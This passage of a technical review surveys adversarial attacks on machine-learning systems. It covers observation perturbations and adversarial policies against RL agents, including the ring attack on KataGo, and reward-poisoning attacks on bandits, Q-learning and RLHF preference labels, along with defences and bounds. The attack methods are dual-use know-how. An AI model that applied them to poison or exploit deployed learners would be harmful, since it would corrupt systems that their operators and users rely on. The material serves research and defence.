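Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that a decade of research has brought little progress even on small perturbations of images. They call this a "toy" problem because the attacker's goal and limits are easy to state, and say it remains largely unsolved. Their main concern is language models, where they consider defences such as filters on requests and answers harder to evaluate because "harmful" has no formal definition.

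For images, the paper offers no new measurements and cites mostly work from 2017 to 2020. The leaderboard results are more favourable. On CIFAR-10, the best network misclassified 56% of images under attack at 8/255 in 2018, but only about 25% in 2025. The ImageNet record rose by 11.4 points in a single step. These gains were measured with AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks, which have held up well, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain them.

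Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, when the best network reached 65.87%, but by only 9 points in the following five years. The best network still misclassifies one image in four after a change that most people would overlook. The basic method is still the one from 2017, and much of the later gain came from synthetic images, larger networks and longer training.

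Rando and colleagues make a stronger case against how researchers test defences. According to Carlini and colleagues, by early 2025 later work had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. Sabre passed review at a top conference with mathematically impossible results. Reviewers could have caught the problem with two simple checks: whether accuracy ever rises under attack, and whether it falls to the level of guessing when the attacker may change the image enough to erase it.

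## Attacks on trained agents that act over many steps

One mistake can make an agent more likely to make others, because each action changes the situation it faces next. In contrast, misreading one picture doesn't make a classifier less accurate on the next. Suppose a delivery robot makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar streets and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If an attacker causes a single wrong turn and the robot spends the next ten steps in unfamiliar streets, the expected number of mistakes over those steps rises from 0.1 to 2, with no further attack.

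The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. Rewards matter only while an agent is learning. Most of the research described here on attacking agents after training uses one of two methods. The attacker can falsify the agent's observations, so that it acts on false information about its situation, or take part as an opponent and create real situations that the agent handles badly. The second method requires no access to the agent's cameras or data.

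### Altering what the agent observes

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that play Atari games from screen images. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make it less likely. They altered every frame and tested agents trained with three methods on four games. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more.

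That change is about a quarter of one brightness step, so it disappears when the frame is stored as an ordinary image. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. When the attack could instead change a few pixels by a large amount, the best attack on one agent playing Pong added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a different agent also lowered scores, though by less, especially if the two agents were trained with different methods.

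Most frames don't matter much. In Pong, the paddle's movements have little effect while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

Suppose the ball is close and the agent would move up with probability 0.90, stay with 0.08 and move down with 0.02. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, c, is then 0.88. When the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so c is only 0.03. An attacker who alters frames only when c is above a threshold β of 0.5 would alter the first frame but not the second. For each attacked frame, Lin and colleagues used a Carlini and Wagner attack to make the agent choose its least preferred action. Across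 five games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

The same researchers also tried to steer agents to a chosen state. They trained a network to predict future frames, used it to plan a series of actions that would lead to the target, and altered the current frame so that the agent took the first action. Then they planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, the agent reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. The attack worked less well in the other two, which had several randomly moving enemies, because the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could steer an agent into a particular disaster.

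### Planning the best attack

The timed attack uses a rule of thumb to pick its moments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out what the best possible attacker would do. In their formulation, the true state is s, but the agent receives a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted alterations. The agent chooses its action for ŝ, while the world changes according to s. If the attacker always plays as well as possible, the agent's expected total reward from state s is

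$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here p is the probability that action a leads from s to s', R is the reward for that step, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Because of the last term, the attacker also considers later steps. Suppose one false observation makes the agent lose 1 point immediately, after which it recovers. Another causes no immediate loss but leads to a state where the attacker can take away 5 points on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the second causes a discounted loss of 4.5 points, so the best attacker chooses it even though it gains nothing immediately.

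This is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's action is the choice of ŝ, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the frozen agent is part of its environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used this result to train attackers with standard learning algorithms, without the agent's gradients. On two simulated walking robots, a strong earlier attack had left the agent with less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned attack made the robots move backwards, so their reward became negative.

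The 2021 paper also shows that agents without neural networks can be vulnerable. In its example, an agent on a small grid looks up the best action for each square in a table. The agent always reaches its goal when it receives its correct position. If an attacker can misreport that position by one square, the agent repeatedly hits a trap and never reaches the goal. Perfect image recognition would not help this agent, but remembering its earlier observations and moves could.

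Adversarial training works fairly well for classifiers but can fail badly for agents. In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary Pong agent won by the maximum of 21 points, but lost by 21 when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 1/255. An agent trained with half its frames under attack still lost by 21, and without an attack it won by only about 10 on average. Zhang and colleagues instead penalized the agent during training if the permitted pixel changes could alter its action, much like the TRADES loss for classifiers. That agent won by 21 with or without the attack.

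On a simulated humanoid, the strongest attack in the earlier tests cut an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884, but it cut the reward of an agent trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074. The learned attacks of 2021 further reduced the rewards of some agents trained with the penalty, so the earlier results for walking robots probably overstate how robust these agents are.

### Opponents that win without playing well

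A pedestrian can't edit the pixels in a car's camera, but can change the images it captures by stepping into the road. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether an opponent could make an agent fail through its actions alone. They used two-player games between simulated robots, including one in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The agents under attack had trained for at least 680 million steps by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself and its opponents.

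The researchers froze one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it. At each step both agents chose an action, and the simulator moved their robots. At the end, the opponent received a positive reward if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew. Because the victim's policy never changed, the opponent faced an ordinary one-player learning problem. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

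The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the blocker was not simply good at blocking, the researchers hid its position from the runner:

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that can see it | Wins against a runner that cannot |
|---|---|---|
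| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal opponent, as one would expect, but became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversarial one. The adversary must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time. In a penalty-kick game, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so the adversary's success there is weaker evidence of a special attack.

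The method's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It also did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an opponent with fewer joints has less control over what the victim observes, though the two kinds of body also differ in other ways.

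Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first. However, it won by tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. The extra training may therefore have removed the runner's stranger weakness but left it vulnerable to being tripped.

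### How a weak player beats KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their failures might have come from a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested a much stronger agent, the freely available Go program KataGo. Go is a board game in which a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* per move measures how much the search explores. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

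The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required being able to run the network on any position but not access to the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones.

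The first such adversary was trained only against versions of KataGo that did not search, and it won 99.9% of games against the strongest of them. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the corrected program, increasing KataGo's search in stages, and used about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

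The new adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
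|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows include the passing rule. Without it, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits was 97.3%. More search helps KataGo, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

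The adversary is a poor player that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo.

People can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two free stones in a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Observers had considered even one win a success. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports. The two handicaps are eleven stones apart, which is a very large gap in Go, although the playing conditions differed.

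Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat such programs. Human players adapted better and used the ring attack to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three attempts at a defence

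KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

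Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was a longer run of this same practice on selected positions. Another was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

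New ring attacks beat all three:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates don't show which defences are stronger, because the attacks had different amounts of training. The amount of search also made a large difference in some cases. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attack that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. The developers had added positions from that attack to KataGo's training by February 2024, but another adversary still beat the May 2024 version in more than half of games at 65,536 visits.

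The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

The nine rounds of training protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced. With 16 or more visits, each new version usually beat every earlier adversary. But an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training this adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the program it attacked.

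The transformer's losses show that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. An agent that practises against near copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these rings on purpose, so training does not correct how it judges them. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would do better.

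### Average strength and worst-case reliability

The Go results separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. If W(π, o) is the probability that policy π beats opponent o, then

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[W(\pi, o)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{o} W(\pi, o)$$

where D is the range of opponents the agent normally meets. Against people who play normally, KataGo's average at 4,096 visits is close to 100%. Its worst case, for the version that Wang and colleagues attacked, is at most 2.7%, because the adversary won 97.3% of games. As with classifiers, an attack can only put an upper limit on the worst case.

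In theory, ideal self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go also looked like a favourable case in practice, because an attacker can make only legal moves and learning to handle ring attacks correctly does not weaken a player's ordinary games. KataGo's failure is therefore strong evidence against assuming that high average skill makes an agent reliable, but weaker evidence about how often other skilled agents have such gaps. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked differ from KataGo in both skill and task.

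One objection is that the defenders haven't trained enough. Wang and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical. Attacks on the patched versions did take more computation for a given win rate, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against the rest. A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two errors that training can remove, or there may always be another exploit, however many the developers fix.

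The repeated success of ring attacks so far suggests that KataGo learns to handle particular rings but not the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. This is evidence that small patches won't fix the weakness, but no one has tested what training on a hundred times as many varied attacks would achieve. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that used for defensive training in the nine-round experiment.

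Some agents can now be attacked with methods that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate moves in a board game. One of its attacks picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

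Repeated training also needs attackers that keep improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the agent's losses can stay weak, so the agent learns to resist little more than weak attacks. Its method gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail. Something similar may have happened in Go, where three of the nine adversaries did relatively poorly against the version of the agent they had trained against, apparently because their training got stuck.

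AI coding agents can also write the attacks and defences. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), they did so over eight generations for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. On the humanoid, the attackers began to target the new defence in the fifth and sixth generations. Each robot had only one run, so the experiment can't show which side gains in the long term.

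The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how a current version would do. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark but no test. A better check would be to train fresh adversaries against successive versions of KataGo and record how much computation each adversary needs to win half its games at a fixed number of visits. If the computation needed for attack rose much faster than the computation needed for defence, patching would be working.

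Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting agents keep learning during use, because all these attacks rely on the agent being frozen. A frozen agent makes the same mistake however often an opponent exploits it. An agent that updates could learn from its losses, but it would be learning from feedback that an opponent can influence.

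## Steering a learner by altering its rewards

Unlike false observations, false rewards change an agent's policy, so anyone who controls the rewards can teach the agent new mistakes. It is easiest to calculate how much an attacker must alter the rewards when the learner has no states to track and repeatedly chooses among the same options.

### Bandits and regret

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and receives a random reward from it, without seeing what rewards the other options would have given. A news site faces this problem when it picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks. It has to try unfamiliar headlines to learn how good they are (*exploration*), but each trial may show a visitor a bad one.

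The learner's *regret* after T rounds is the expected reward it gave up by not choosing the best option every time:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{I_t}\Big]$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and I_t is the option chosen in round t. A *no-regret* learner's total regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

UCB1, a standard algorithm of this kind, picks the option with the highest value of

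$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where μ̂ᵢ is the option's average reward so far and nᵢ is the number of times the learner has chosen it. After 1,000 rounds, the second term is 1.18 for an option chosen 10 times and 0.12 for one chosen 990 times. An option with a low average therefore gets another chance if the learner has rarely tried it.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two options pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average. The standard bound for UCB1 says that the expected number of times it picks the worse option is at most

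$$\frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

where Δ is the difference between the two averages. With Δ = 0.4 and a million rounds, that is about 695 picks and a regret of about 280.

### The attacker pays only for exploration

Now suppose an attacker wants the learner to choose the second option. Whenever the learner picks the first, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The first option's average reward then appears to be 0.4, which is 0.1 below the second's, so the same bound now limits how often the learner will try the first option.

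| First option appears to pay | Picks of the first option, at most | Total alteration, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.2 | 1,230 | 860 |
| 0 | 450 | 400 |

Making each alteration larger reduces the total alteration, because the clearer difference between the options makes the learner return to the first one less often. In every row, the learner chooses the second option in about 99% of rounds or more and gives up 0.4 in reward each time, for a total loss of nearly 400,000.

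The attacker could instead raise the second option's reward to 1. This would mean adding 0.5 in almost every round, about 500,000 in total, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the altered option. Lowering the better option's reward takes little total change because the learner soon stops choosing that option, and the attacker then has to alter the reward only when the learner explores.

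Altering rewards can steer any learner with low regret. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves this with two situations that look identical to the learner. In one, nobody interferes, and the two options give rewards of 0.25 and 0.125. In the other, the second option's true reward is 0.375, but an attacker lowers it to 0.125 whenever the learner picks that option.

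If the learner's regret without an attack is at most R, it picks the second option at most 8R times in the first situation, since each pick adds 0.125 to its regret. The same limit must hold in the second situation, where it receives the same rewards. The attacker changes the reward by 0.25 for each of those picks, or at most 2R in total, while the learner loses 0.125 in each remaining round. A learner that performs better without an attack can therefore be misled with smaller total changes to its rewards.

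### Attacking without knowing the averages

The attacker in the table knew that the options gave rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks that do not need this information. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and keeps the same averages as the learner. When the learner picks an option other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that option's altered average below the target's, with a margin for uncertainty.

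The researchers proved that the total alteration grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, both for UCB and for a simpler method, ε-greedy. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average reward but sometimes picks one at random, in this case less often as the rounds go on. In a simulation with ε-greedy, where the target gave 0.1 less reward than the other option, the learner chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. With UCB, the learner chose the target in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without an attack.

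The attacker altered UCB's rewards mostly near the start. A few very low rewards reduce an option's average so much that the learner avoids it for a long time. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack whose total change to the rewards grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves the first lower bound on the total change an attack needs.

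In these results, the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, which is unrealistic for many systems. If the reward is a click, worth 1 or 0, the attacker can't make the first option look worse than zero, as in the last row of the table. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a new analysis. Their attacker can also change every reward before it reaches the learner, like someone who had broken into the software that matches clicks to headlines. A person with a few fake accounts controls only the rewards from those accounts.

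### Following the learner's progress

In a longer task, a reward also affects the learner's estimates for earlier states. *Q-learning* stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

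Here α is the step size, s' is the next state and δ is the attacker's change to the reward. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) limited each δ to between −Δ and Δ and asked when an attacker could force the learner to adopt a chosen policy.

Altering the reward by Δ at every step adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, so in the long run it can't shift an estimate by more than Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, that limit is 0.1. The attacker can therefore lower the best action's estimate by up to 0.1 and raise another action's by up to 0.1. If the best action's value is more than 0.2 above every other action's in every state, the learner will eventually find the correct policy despite these alterations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should choose rewards that leave a wide gap between good and bad actions.

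They tested the idea on a row of five squares, where each move costs 0.1 and reaching the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wanted the learner to bump into the left-hand wall whenever it was on the leftmost square. No attack can achieve this in the long run if Δ is below 0.0069, and the theory guarantees that some attack can if Δ is above 0.132. The theory doesn't establish whether an attack can succeed between these values, though attacks worked in the experiments at Δ = 0.1.

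An attack that changes the reward for a given action in a given state by the same amount every time is slow, because it must wait for the learner to reach the right states by chance. If the learner explores on 10% of steps and goes left on half of those, it takes an unwanted step left with probability 0.05. Two such steps in a row have a probability of 0.0025, and each further step makes the sequence 20 times less likely. The time needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

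An *adaptive* attacker watches the learner's current estimates. It uses rewards to lead the learner to the state farthest from the start where the attacker wants a different action, changes the learner's action there, and then moves on to the next such state. If the attacker cares about only a few states, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of states, not exponentially.

On the five squares, under the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2, the learner's policy differed from the one the attacker wanted on an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30. The comparison is uneven because the adaptive attack used a larger Δ, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. But larger alterations helped the fixed attacks only a little, so most of the difference probably comes from adapting. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage over fixed ones.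 The attacker also had to know the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's estimates at every step.

### Environments that resist cheap attacks

A limit on each alteration doesn't show how much an attacker must alter the rewards in total. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when an attacker can force a chosen policy with a *sublinear* total alteration, one that grows more slowly than the number of episodes (complete runs of the task). They did this for *linear Markov decision processes*, in which a list of d features φ(s, a) describes each pair of state s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in them.

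Write π† for the policy that the attacker wants and θ† for the weights that the altered rewards should suggest. The test is to solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\;\; & \epsilon \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & Q^\dagger(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q^\dagger(s,a) + \epsilon \\
& \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta^\dagger = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta \\
& \|\theta^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}
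\end{aligned}$$

for every state s that the target policy visits and every other action a, with separate weights for each step of an episode. Q† stands for the action values under the altered rewards. The first constraint makes the target action better than any other by at least ε. The second leaves the target action's own reward unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner does as the attacker wants. The third keeps the altered rewards within reasonable limits. This is a *convex* program, which standard software can solve reliably when there are finitely many states and actions.

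If the largest possible ε is positive, the attack works for the same reason as in the bandit example. The altered rewards make the target policy the best one, so a no-regret learner departs from it in only a small share of episodes, and the attacker alters rewards only in those episodes. If ε is zero or negative, no sublinear attack can force the policy on every no-regret learner. The proof uses a standard no-regret learner with no special protection.

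Which case applies depends on the features. Suppose a task has a single step and two options. The first has features (1, 0), the second has features (0.5, 0), and the weights are (0.8, 0.4), so the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. The attacker wants the learner to choose the second option. A learner that uses these features always estimates the first option's reward as twice the second's, so it prefers the first as long as the second's reward appears to be positive. An attacker who leaves the second option's reward alone can't make that option look better than the first.

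If the first option instead has the features (0.6, 0.8), its true reward is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.8, but that reward now depends partly on the second weight, which doesn't affect the other option. By making that weight look like −0.5, the attacker lowers the first option's apparent reward to 0.08. The second option's reward is still 0.4, so it now looks better by 0.32. The two tasks have the same true rewards, but only this one can be attacked with little effort.

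Yang, Xu and Lai found a similar dependence on geometry in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). The attacker reverses labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. The answers' features determine whether the attack is feasible and how many labels the attacker must reverse.

### Testing the prediction

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay horizontal instead of upright. None of these tasks is naturally linear, so the researchers trained a network to find features that made each approximately linear. Each training run produced different features, so the criterion could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 versions predicted to be vulnerable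 and 100 predicted to be robust, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted the attacker's policy | Predicted robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The prediction was usually right, but the attack still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the versions predicted to be robust. Because results varied between runs, robustness here depends on the learned features, not on the robot or the car. The researchers say their result may not guarantee anything about the original, non-linear task. A designer could still use the test to choose between sets of features that perform equally well.

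"Robust" has a narrow meaning here too. An attacker who alters rewards by 0.01 per episode changes them by a total of 10,000 over a million episodes. This total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the theorem doesn't rule out such an attack, even though the changes may be easy for the attacker to make. The theorem also concerns an attacker who wants the learner to follow one particular policy in every state that policy visits. Someone who only wants the learner to do badly has many more ways to succeed.

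### Learners that allow for corruption

UCB1 treats every reward it receives as genuine. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents a bandit algorithm whose regret grows linearly with the total corruption C, defined as the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward. One of the paper's examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly makes an advertisement appear without clicking on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better.

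The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners side by side. The fast ones settle on a decision quickly but are easy to mislead. The slow ones take part in only a small, random share of rounds and can overrule the fast ones. If a slow learner acts in 1% of rounds and the attacker alters rewards by 100 in total, that learner receives only about 1 unit of corruption. The algorithm doesn't need to know the total corruption in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any learner that keeps the usual logarithmic regret without corruption must have regret that grows at least linearly with corruption. Their algorithm's regret bound multiplies the corruption by other factors, including one that depends on how close the options are. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm for which corruption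 is mostly added to the regret instead of being multiplied by such factors.

These guarantees are consistent with the attacks that need little total change to the rewards, because they assume a weaker attacker, who has to alter the rewards before knowing which option the learner will pick. In the worked example, such an attacker would have to lower the first option's reward in all million rounds, for a total change of 500,000 instead of 5,500. An attacker who sees the choice first can concentrate on the rounds in which a slow learner acts, so random participation no longer helps.

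*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) deals with this stronger attacker. If the learner knows that the total alteration is at most C, it knows that the attack can shift an average over N rewards by at most C/N, and it adds that amount to its usual margin of error. It tries all the options in turn and drops one only when its average reward is below the highest average by more than twice the combined margin.

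Suppose C is 5,500 for the two options with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and ignore random variation. Without an attack, the learner needs 27,500 picks of each option before it can safely drop the second, so its regret is 11,000. If the attacker uses the whole budget to lower the first option's rewards, the learner needs 41,250 picks of each, and its regret is 16,500. UCB1's regret would be nearly 400,000 with an attack but at most about 280 without one, so the protection greatly increases regret when nobody attacks.

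A learner that doesn't know C does worse. The best such algorithm Wang and colleagues describe has regret of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, an attack budget of order √T, about 1,000, is enough to make this guarantee useless. An attacker who must fix the reward before seeing the learner's choice would need a budget proportional to T. A system that hides its choice until the reward is fixed can therefore be much harder to attack than one that reveals it, even with the same learning algorithm.

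### A limit on what poisoned data can do

An operator can try to calculate the most damage that any attacker could do to an existing learner, instead of designing a new one. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) does this for learners that update their parameters θ after each new data point. Each point is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. The attacker sees everything the learner has done so far and uses this to choose the poisoned value z.

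Let ℓ(θ) be the harm that the attacker wants to maximise, and let θ' be the parameters after the next update. For any function λ, the long-run average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

Because λ can't keep rising forever, its changes average out to zero over time. The average of the whole expression therefore equals the average harm, so the average harm can't exceed the expression's maximum. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy.

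For example, suppose a learner keeps a running average θ, updated by θ' = (1 − η)θ + ηz for each data point z. Honest data average 0, and an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data tries to push θ up by inserting values z_a between −1 and 1. The harm is θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in λ is −θ + εz_a. Adding the harm θ leaves εz_a, which is at most ε. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the attacker therefore cannot raise the long-run average of θ above 0.05, even if the attacker watches the learner at every step.

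For harder problems, someone has to find a good λ, and a poor choice gives a limit too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues have so far worked out practical calculations for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the calculation for classifiers on pairs of image classes from three datasets, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. They also tested a linear model that scores the helpfulness and correctness of a language model's answers, trained on HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The attacks they tried on the image classifiers always did less harm than the calculated limit. This agrees with the proof but doesn't show how close the best possible attack would come to the limit. The limit also depended strongly on settings such as the learning rate, so an operator can use it to choose safer settings.

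The calculation doesn't yet cover a bandit, because it assumes that the honest data always come from the same source, whatever the learner does. In a bandit, misleading the learner about an option also reduces the honest data it collects about that option. Attacks that succeed with little alteration of the rewards rely on this effect.

### Agents trained on corrupted rewards

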